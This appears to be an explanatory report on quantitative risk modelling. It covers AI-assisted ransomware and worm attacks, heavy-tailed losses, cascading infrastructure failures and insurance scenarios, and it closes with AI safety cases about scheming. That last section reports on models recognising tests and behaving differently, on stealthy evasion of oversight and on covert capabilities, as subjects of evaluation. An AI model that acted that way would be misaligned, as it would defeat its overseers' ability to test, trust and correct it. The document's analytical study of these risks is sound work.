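|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 5 | 10 | 40 | 18.3 |
| Attempts per gang | 75 | 200 | 500 | 258 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 6% | 15% | 7.7% |
| Damage per success | $0.4m | $0.8m | $2m | $1.07m |

Multiplying the four middle values, which are also the medians, gives $96 million. A simulation might instead draw 40 gangs, 75 attempts, a 6% probability of success and $2 million of damage, which gives $360 million. With only 81 possible combinations, we can list them all instead of sampling. Their median is $120 million and their mean is $387 million, four times the product of the medians. The worst combination comes to $6 billion and accounts for nearly a fifth of the mean.

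If the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the right expected loss. If they are not, even that fails:

| How the factors vary | Mean annual loss |
|---|---|
| Independently | $387 million |
| All four are low, middle or high together | $2,033 million |
| More gangs go with a lower probability of success | $197 million |

All three rows have the same individual ranges, and multiplying the medians gives $96 million each time. The second row could describe a year in which one new tool makes attacks easier, more common and more damaging. The third could describe AI that attracts many unskilled new attackers.

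### What the nine models found

The other eight scenarios needed thousands of estimates, more than nine experts could produce. Murray and colleagues therefore used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Both the simulated experts and the human panel made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the model multiplies the estimates together. If the number of gangs, attempts per gang and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be only 2.7% of the human figure (0.3³). The human panel did estimate a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten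 times the simulated experts' figure.

The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than people did, perhaps because all five were versions of the same model. Their estimates sometimes fell as the AI's assumed ability rose, although the instructions stated that an AI able to do a harder task could also do all the easier ones.

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur email fraud. No single factor was the main cause in every scenario. Expected losses rose further when AI was assumed to solve every task in both benchmarks. The network can be updated with new scores, and anyone assessing a late-2026 model would need to enter that model's scores.

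Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms. One explanation, given in the simulated experts' rationales, is that unreliable AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other is that the baseline ranges extended far upwards, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off high values lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same, so some of the apparent fall may have nothing to do with AI. The same effect may have hidden part of the increase in the scenarios where losses rose.

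The published figures for smaller firms with and without AI also can't be compared directly. The baseline of $102 million a year is a product of most likely values, whereas the $103 million figure with AI is the peak of a very skewed simulated distribution, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI makes almost no difference. Multiplying the most likely values with AI, as was done for the baseline, gives about $260 million, or two and a half times the baseline.

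The probability of success has the same problem. With AI assistance, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to about 11%, but the most likely value of the simulated product is only 1.6%.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. These comparisons also need some caution, because the two apparent falls suggest that the choice of ranges can change the direction of a result as well as its size.

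A model can be useful before its numbers are reliable. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online essay, the first large risk study of American nuclear plants produced disputed probabilities but made operators write down assumptions they had never stated. A reader of the ransomware model can likewise change one assumption, such as the 40% share of gangs that both lock and steal data, and see how the total changes.

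### GovAI's worm model

Halstead and Righetti chose a simpler model for data-damaging worms. They argue that every extra parameter gives researchers another choice that is hard to check, and that errors in different parameters may well be correlated. They identified the main obstacle to such attacks as the skill needed to write an "elite exploit", their term for one that works on more than ten million machines, gives the attacker a high level of control and needs no action by the victim.

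Their forecasts assume that AI has removed much of this obstacle. In the scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it estimates pᵢ, the annual probability of an attack, by multiplying the probability that the class's members could launch a worm by the probability that at least one would be willing to. The chance of at least one attack in a year from any class is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅).

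Suppose that the five probabilities are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The chance of at least one attack is 12.4%, slightly less than their sum because two classes might attack in the same year. If AI raises the second class from 2% to 20%, the chance of at least one attack rises to 28.5%. If each year with an attack brings $10 billion in damage, the expected loss rises from $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion a year.

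The formula covers only the first major attack in a year. A first attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not try to model either response.

The formula has no separate term for the number of attackers in a class, so it can underestimate the chance that at least one of them is able to attack. If a class has ten willing members, each with an independent 25% chance of being able to attack, the probability that at least one can is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, whereas capability times willingness gives 25%. Halstead and Righetti avoid the problem formally by assuming that everyone in a class is equally capable, but that assumption fits poorly with a scenario in which only a quarter of one class gains the skill. They write that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

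The researchers surveyed 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts in mid-2025, then 13 superforecasters and 4 experts around the end of the year. With so few experts, one or two could noticeably shift the median. The researchers also recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

Respondents estimated the capability and willingness of each class. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage estimates themselves and calculated that AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to expected losses. They also asked respondents directly for the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. This gives a check that doesn't depend on the model's structure.

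| Direct question, median answers | Without further AI progress | With AI that enables elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a $10 billion worm, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Probability of a $10 billion worm, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms in 2026, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms in 2026, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

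The experts' probability rose about 3.5-fold and the superforecasters' threefold. Both groups' starting estimates are plausible given the record of one worm this size, NotPetya, in 16 years, or about 6% a year.

Halstead and Righetti found the baseline figures for expected damage implausible. These figures are at least ten times the historical average of about $0.7 billion a year. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap, because worms spread exponentially and the largest few should do most of the damage.

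The question format may partly explain the high figures. Respondents gave probabilities for ranges of total damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by an amount of damage and added the results. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds $1–10 billion to the expected total, though few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Respondents could correct the calculated total if it looked wrong, but the medians remained high.

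Sixteen years of records are too few to test a 0.1% annual chance. A trillion-dollar loss is also ten times Halstead and Righetti's worst-case estimate for either 2017 worm, which is a stronger reason for doubt.

The relative increase is more consistent than the baseline, and is between three and five times on both direct questions. This agreement is only modest support, because the same people answered both questions and had all read a shortened draft of the report that presented elite exploits as the main obstacle.

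The 41% and 15% forecasts are conditional, and 2025 models were too weak at writing exploits to meet the condition. The median expert expected AI to reach the required level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Claude Mythos appeared, Halstead and Righetti judged both dates too late. They do not think the condition has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards is public, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

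### Dependence between the parts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts held to identify what the field still lacks. Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper. According to the paper, simpler cyber models often treat factors as independent or only weakly related, and Bayesian networks can represent the missing connections.

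Those connections increase the number of probabilities experts must estimate. If a step depends on five yes-or-no conditions, an expert may have to estimate 32 probabilities (2⁵) instead of one. Jackson and colleagues cite this growth and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as limits on the approach. SaferAI's network avoids much of the extra estimation by treating each step as a complete success or failure, but in a real attack, a clumsy break-in might succeed and still leave traces that make the next step harder.

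The worm model's formula also assumes that the five classes act independently. In 2017 they did not, because both groups that attacked used material from the same leak. When classes depend on the same leak or AI release, then for given values of pᵢ, at least one attack in a year is less likely than the formula gives, but several attacks are more likely. A model of only the first attack would miss the damage from the others.

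### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Murray and colleagues leave new defences out of their model because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Halstead and Righetti's formula also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, although their respondents could allow for such gains when answering the direct questions. The modelled increases therefore include attackers' gains from AI but no response from defenders.

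Because an attack needs every step to succeed, a defence that halves the probability of any one step halves the expected loss. Working safeguards on the AI model would also reduce the risk, but both risk models assume unrestricted access by default. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards. Halstead and Righetti asked about two alternatives to an unrestricted release: a closed model with safeguards, and a four-month head start for selected defenders. The median respondent in each group expected less risk from either alternative, though individual answers about the size of these effects varied widely.

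Criminals and victims also change their behaviour for reasons other than AI. In one industry survey that Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A fall of that size could offset a doubling in the number of successful attacks. Flat losses after a new AI model appears therefore do not by themselves show that the model had no effect.

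### Scenarios outside the models

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much it would change total cyber risk. Adding up the estimates for the nine scenarios would not give that figure, because Murray and colleagues defined each scenario narrowly to make it easier to estimate. Some scenarios also overlap. One covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them, but most of the harm comes later, when the buyers use the passwords for ransomware. Counting that harm under both password theft and ransomware would inflate the total.

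Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to model because their baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by an uplift ratio still gives zero. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that nuclear and aerospace risk models work best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and no such list exists for general-purpose AI.

They also note that existing cyber frameworks assume human attackers whose methods change slowly. The ransomware model partly relies on this assumption. Its lowest estimate, 150 attempts a year, is based on the time available to a gang of ten, with six people working on attacks and each attempt taking about five days of work. AI agents that did most of this work would remove the limit set by the gang's time. Yet the simulated experts' most likely figure rose only from 200 attempts to 215 with the AI of October 2025, and to 250 with AI that could solve every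 benchmark task.

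## Estimating severity, from computer worms to infrastructure failure

In their worm model, Halstead and Righetti assumed an attack would cost between $1 billion and $150 billion. The top of that range is 150 times the bottom, so the choice of a figure within it can affect the estimate far more than the roughly threefold rise respondents expected in the chance of a very costly attack.

### Heavy tails

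Losses often have a heavy tail, meaning that the few largest events account for most of the total. Suppose that every incident of some kind costs at least m = $1 million and that losses follow a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

median = m × 2^(1/a)

mean = m × a / (a − 1)

A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1.1, the median loss is $1.9 million but the mean is $11 million. About 93% of incidents cost less than the mean, so an analyst who has seen only a handful will usually underestimate it. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average loss on record tends to climb as the record gets longer. (In Clauset and Woodard's main model of terrorist attacks, a was about 1.4, with severity measured in deaths.)

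The largest event on record is a poor guide to the largest possible one. In this example, the biggest of 20 incidents would typically cost about $22 million and the biggest of 200 about $170 million, although the hazard is the same. Incidents above $22 million account for 74% of the expected loss, but a typical set of 20 incidents includes none of them. When a new incident exceeds the previous largest, it costs 1.9 times as much at the median and 11 times as much on average.

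*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The name comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that people assume the largest thing of any kind they have seen is the largest that exists.

Real losses have a ceiling, since a worm cannot wipe more computers than exist. If no incident in the example could cost more than $1 billion, the mean would fall from $11 million to $6.0 million. With a ceiling of $100 billion, it would be $7.8 million. Even a rough upper bound therefore helps to estimate the mean, because when a is 1.1, only a very large error in the bound changes the mean by much. The bound matters more when the tail is heavier.

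### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve gives the probability of losing more than each possible amount in a stated period. Insurers often build one from two parts, the number of events and the loss from each. If events follow the Poisson formula at a rate of λ a year, the annual probability of at least one loss above x is:

1 − e^(−λ × P(loss > x))

*Dark Speculation* starts from the same two parts. Its simplest version assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, and the paper then moves to a more general model. The table compares an exponential distribution with the power law above, assuming five incidents a year and a mean loss of $11 million for both.

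| At least one incident costing more than | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 87% | 33% |
| $100 million | 0.06% | 3.1% |
| $1 billion | Practically zero | 0.25% |
| $10 billion | Practically zero | 0.02% |

The expected loss is $55 million a year under either curve, but a loss above $100 million is about 55 times as likely under the power law as under the other curve. Most incidents under the power law are small, so it looks like the milder hazard in an ordinary year.

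Insurers also read the curve in the other direction, from a probability to a loss. A loss with a return period of 200 years has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Here that loss is $76 million under the exponential curve and about $530 million under the power law. The chance of exceeding it at least once in the next 50 years is 22%, although some readers take the name to mean that such a loss is two centuries away.

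### How bad could a worm be?

In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms did much less damage than the exploits they used could have done. WannaCry's kill switch stopped it early, and NotPetya used its leaked exploit to spread within networks but not between them. Halstead and Righetti used four methods to estimate what worst-case versions of the two worms would have cost that year.

| Method | Damage | Likely direction of error |
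|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps growing for another 2–13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Upper end too high |
| NotPetya hurts the whole world as much as it hurt Ukraine | $408 billion | Unreliable, probably too high |
| Cost of replacing destroyed computers | $25 billion | Too low |
| Lloyd's "Bashe" scenarios | $85–193 billion | Unclear |

Extrapolating from a worm's early growth overstates the damage it would do. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, and the number was doubling every 1.2 hours. At that pace, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers with vulnerable versions of Windows in 13 more hours if nobody had installed the patch. At WannaCry's cost per infection, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion. But a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines and victims disconnect theirs. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because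 a firm that has already stopped work with 10% of its computers infected loses much less when the other 90% are infected.

The $408 billion figure comes from a Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. Halstead and Righetti applied this share to a world economy of $81.7 trillion. They have little confidence in the claim, which is hard to verify. The method also assumes that every other country would suffer as badly as Ukraine, the attackers' chosen target.

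The replacement cost estimate uses another official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers. Applying that rate to about 2 billion computers worldwide gives 100 million destroyed machines. At $500 each, replacing them would cost $50 billion, but the published figure is $25 billion. Both figures understate the total cost because they exclude lost business and the cost of repairing salvageable machines.

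The insurance market Lloyd's of London published the Bashe scenarios in 2019. In them, an employee opens an email containing a worm, which spreads through the company and then mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. It encrypts roughly 30 million computers in the mildest scenario and 73 million in the worst, or 1.5% to 3.6% of the world's total. Most of the loss comes from interrupted business, and clean-up accounts for about a tenth.

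These scenarios could be too severe or too mild. The two worse ones assume a worm that works on 97% of devices, whereas WannaCry could attack about 20%. But a worm that spreads without anyone opening an email could spread further. Lloyd's also assumed that a worm would infect 10–20% of the computers at most affected companies, but WannaCry infected 90% of those at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. The scenarios' cost per infected computer is about $2,600–2,800, below Halstead and Righetti's estimates of $4,000–17,000 for WannaCry and about $17,000 for NotPetya.

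Halstead and Righetti gave most weight to the Bashe scenarios and estimated a worst case of about $100 billion in 2017. They consider this near the high end of the damage a worm could do today, because security has improved. They use a rough upper bound of about $150 billion, close to the middle Bashe scenario of $159 billion. This leaves some room for error above the 2017 figure, but it is a judgement about plausibility and not a physical limit.

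Halstead and Righetti put the lower end of the range at $10 billion when they discuss damage but at $1 billion when they describe the risk model. If every doubling of damage within the range is equally likely, using the smaller figure reduces the mean from about $52 billion per attack to about $30 billion.

### Shared faults and cascades

Infrastructure operators protect themselves with backups, which work well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that a control centre has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables both generators, for example because they use the same contaminated fuel or the same faulty software.

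Let p be the chance that one backup fails and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all of them. Then:

P(all n backups fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, the second backup reduces the risk about ninefold, rather than the hundredfold expected if failures were independent. A third backup of the same kind adds almost nothing. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem quickly. Even at that rate, 1,000 trials have a 34% chance of producing no double failure.

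In a cascade, one failure causes the next. When a power line fails, for example, its load moves to other lines and may overload them. If each failure causes r further failures on average, and r is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 failures when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Individual cascades vary widely around this average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution and r is 0.9, 41% of cascades stop at the first component, while a few grow far beyond ten. Cascades are one way a system made of ordinary parts can produce heavy-tailed losses.

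On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that disrupted much of the world's business at once, an example of a common-cause failure. The update affected 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that this was under 1% of Windows machines. Yet one in four Fortune 500 companies suffered a disruption, including every airline on the list, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Travellers who planned to switch to another airline if theirs failed may well have found that the same fault had disrupted both.

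Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the average loss at $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. The company's chief executive said the worldwide total could reach $15 billion, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion*. Parametrix sells insurance for such outages and published its figures within five days, so they are early estimates from an interested party. If they are roughly right, an accident that destroyed no data cost more than the WannaCry attack. The number of affected computers was a poor measure of severity, because so many of them ran services that other people depended on.

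### Scenarios for events that have not happened

No cyberattack has yet blacked out a large part of the United States, so analysts have to estimate the loss from a hypothetical one. *Business Blackout* (2015), a joint study by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes malicious software that infects the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States and stays there for months before the attack. The attackers infect more than 100 sites. Protective equipment makes an attack impossible at 57% of the control rooms, but the attackers still destroy or damage 50 generators.

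Lloyd's counts nearly 700 generators in the region, so the attack directly disables only about 7% of them. The rest of the damage follows as the grid becomes unstable and operators shut down undamaged generators until they know what happened. Power fails for 93 million people across 15 states, for a day or less in some places and for weeks in others. The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

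Insurers would pay $21.4 billion of the $243 billion, or about 9%, so an estimate of the event's severity based on insurance claims would miss more than 90% of the loss.

The study places the scenario within the 1-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand, which implies an annual probability of at least 0.5%. At exactly 0.5%, the $243 billion version would add $1.2 billion to the expected annual loss. Lloyd's stresses that the scenario is improbable and not a prediction. The scenario also predates modern AI, and its attackers hire specialists and spend months on research. Someone using it for AI risk would have to re-estimate those steps, but could keep most of the analysis of what happens once the generators fail.

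The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, released on 14 July, gives scenarios for many more hazards. For each risk, it describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This definition suits an emergency planner deciding how many generators to store. But an exceedance curve based on these scenarios would omit the extremes, which may account for most of the expected harm.

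Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in which attackers take over a water company's control systems with destructive software, and recovery takes months. Officials give this a 5–25% chance and rate the impact "moderate", which can mean up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. Two hundred deaths is four times California's threshold for a catastrophe.

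A national power outage is in the top category for impact, "catastrophic", and in the 1–5% band for likelihood. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, because threats change quickly, and other risks over five, so the percentages for the outage and the attack on a water company are not directly comparable. The annual probability is about 2.5–13% for the attack and about 0.2–1% for an accidental national outage. The attack is therefore about thirteen times as likely as the outage in a given year, although it looks only five times as likely in the register's chart.

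Chris Few, who worked on cyber risk for the energy regulator Ofgem and for National Grid, points to much wider uncertainty. In *Evidence to ESNZ Parliamentary Committee meeting of 3 June 2026*, Few (2026) told MPs that the error bar for a failure of the national transmission system ran from 0.2% to 25% in the register's 2025 edition. Few adds that even this range may understate the uncertainty, because the register's impact score covers a single failure, while one advanced attack may be followed by many more. But Few also notes that an attacker would have to defeat several layers of cyber and physical defences to cause tens of billions of pounds of damage.

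Severity estimates can also rise without any new disaster. The 2026 edition raised its impact rating for a water supply failure to "catastrophic" after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. The earlier rating presumably left out some of the ways hospitals, schools and care homes depend on water.

### Attackers with AI and AI in the control room

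AI can add to infrastructure risk by helping attackers break in or by failing after an operator puts it in charge of equipment, and these two risks need separate estimates.

British warnings concentrate on attackers. The UK government expects AI to automate cyberattacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and he linked about 75% of them to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. (Computer Weekly gives the period as January to May, which would more than double the annual rate.) Because the incidents vary widely in size, the count is more useful for estimating how often attackers try than how much harm they could do.

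In 2026, attackers changed the temperature settings of refrigeration systems at European supermarkets and spoiled the food, as ITPro's *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* reports. A French blood bank provider suffered similar attacks. These cases show that attackers can already tamper with physical equipment, but an investigator would have to establish what AI contributed before counting any of the damage as uplift.

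An AI controller can fail without a motivated attacker or a breached firewall. The risk depends on how many sites use the controller, how often it makes a dangerous error, and whether staff or physical safety equipment catch the error in time. The register's method would treat such a failure as an accident and assess its risk over a five-year period.

Common causes matter even more here than in the example of the backup supplies, because many sites may run copies of the same model. Imagine 200 plants, each with a 1% annual chance that its AI controller shuts it down by mistake. If the errors are independent, the expected number of shutdowns is two a year, and the chance of ten or more in a year is about 1 in 25,000. If every error comes from one shared flaw, the expected number is still two, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 200 plants shut down together. Testing one controller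 at one plant would give the same 1% in both cases.

The CrowdStrike outage is a useful precedent for this kind of failure, although an ordinary bad update caused it. Companies had given one supplier's software deep access to their systems and received the same fault within minutes of each other. Rolling out new models gradually, or using different models at different plants, would reduce the risk of many plants failing together, even if each controller became no more reliable.

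### Pricing a disaster in advance

American insurers estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government set up a similar exercise for AI.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The program requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share extreme losses. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, when an estimated 700 or more companies did so. The whole program costs the government $4–7 million a year to run.

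In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the exact coordinates of the crash, the types of building hit and how long the cloud service is down, which is at most 168 hours. Insurers calculate their losses from property damage, business interruption and disability claims, then how much of the total the government would have to cover. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, modelled losses exceeded $240 billion.

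For AI, officials would write scenarios such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and insurers would estimate the losses. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of this work is familiar, because a bioweapon or a cyberattack causes similar kinds of loss whether or not AI is involved. They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears.

The terrorism programme gives less support for that last claim, because it estimates how much a given attack would cost but not how likely it is. A very expensive but almost impossible scenario would still receive a very large estimate. *Dark Speculation* proposes a fuller version in which underwriters also estimate probabilities. It also recommends keeping the people who invent the scenarios independent of those who price them, and repeating the cycle so that each group learns from the other.

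Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the terrorism scenarios are narrow, while an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger other catastrophes. Insurers also know most about the losses they would have to pay, which made up no more than 10–20% of the total in Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. Seven hundred estimates are weaker evidence than they seem if many companies use the same commercial model, because an error in it would affect them all. Finally, a detailed scenario can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

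Scenarios become more useful when someone combines them into an exceedance curve. Suppose that underwriters assess three AI disasters that cannot happen in the same year:

| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Global worm | 0.2% | $150 billion | $300 million |
| Prolonged blackout | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $500 million |

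The chance of losing more than $100 billion in a year is 0.25%, and the expected annual loss is $900 million. More than half of that expected loss comes from the least likely scenario, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. The table omits disasters that nobody has thought of, so if all three rows are exactly right, the true curve is at least this high.

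## Judging the risk from autonomous AI systems

Nobody has yet seen an AI system cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions, so analysts have no past frequency to start from and no agreed account of how such an event would unfold. Engineers, by contrast, know roughly how a blackout spreads, even when they are unsure how much damage it would do.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than usual, because developers replace their leading models every few months. If harmful events occur at a constant rate, three months without one is enough to rule out only rates above about 12 a year with 95% confidence. Analysts can combine the event-free months of several models, but only if they assume the newest model is no more dangerous than the older ones.

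One weakness of tests is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its own models sometimes did this. The company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

Evaluators therefore write out the whole argument that a system is safe, including the parts that no test can settle, and look for places where the argument could fail.

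### A small safety case and its critics

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. Its author divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence behind it. A narrow claim might be that a model can't tamper with a company's software unnoticed, and the evidence might be 50 failed attempts in a test. This evidence supports the claim only if certain assumptions hold, for example that the model was trying to succeed and that the company guards its real software at least as well as the copy in the test. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of the argument a "defeater".

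In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) argue that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. In their view, a scheming model would need both stealth, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled humans could, and situational awareness, the ability to understand itself and its surroundings. They tested the model with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

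Scheming would require both stealth and situational awareness, so a model that lacks either could not scheme. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that a model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If those judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenge the premise that severe harm requires stealth. They cite the CrowdStrike outage and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 when a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change to a privileged system got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. If the evaluator is only 70% confident in the premise, confidence in the whole argument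 falls to 0.7 × 0.96, or 67%. More tests of stealth could not raise it above 70%.

Six people spent about four person-months on the review. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

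Barrett and colleagues rated the test results as moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the abilities on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They published no numerical weights, partly because the 16 evaluations overlap and so are not independent evidence. They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, which matters because many of the gaps would be less serious in a purely exploratory paper.

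### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic has published a longer argument of this type about its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic prefers the name "risk report" to "safety case" because the team described the level of risk they saw and did not argue that it met a limit set in advance.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Its section on misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) makes eight main claims.

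| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment exists that nobody knows about | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | "low" |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
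| 6 | Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |
| 7 | Anthropic's analysis of the possible routes to harm | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | "low" |

Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. Pervasive misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment might appear only under rare conditions that no tester tried.

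Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen in steps. Bowman and colleagues called the risk from Claude Opus 4 in mid-2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up work on safeguards to keep risks low. According to The Next Web, the August report raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low".

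It is hard to tell how large that last change was. The April update recorded an increase without changing the word, so a small further increase might have been enough to change it in August. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The two reports also assess slightly different things, since the relevant section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concerned "sabotage", while the August one concerned "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

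The "very unlikely" in the third claim also needs explaining, because none of the four arguments for it supports that conclusion on its own. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment (its tests for misaligned behaviour) each support "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

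Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds and each argument divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three. Four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four repeat one observation, that nobody has seen such misalignment, the odds fall only to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The actual arguments are probably partly independent, since they draw on different work but mostly assume that serious misalignment would have been visible.

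### How confidence combines

If an argument needs eight independent claims, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

The argument therefore has about a 34% chance of containing a false claim, although each claim looks solid by itself. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, an evaluator would need to be about 99.4% confident in each claim. If a claim is false, the argument fails to establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Even if the conclusion is false, a catastrophe might not follow.

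Anthropic's eight claims are not all needed in this way, because some back each other up. For unknown pervasive misalignment to cause a catastrophe, it has to exist and the safeguards against it have to fail, so the argument holds if Anthropic is right about either. The safeguards in the fifth claim likewise provide a backup if known or context-dependent misalignment turns out to be more harmful than Anthropic expects. The claims about covert capabilities, routes to harm and deliberate engineering have no such backup. Keeping every claim independent at 95%, the chance that the argument holds becomes:

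0.95³ × (1 − 0.05²) × (1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²)) ≈ 0.85

The first term covers the three claims without a backup, which account for nearly all of the remaining doubt. More work on the other five claims would hardly change the total.

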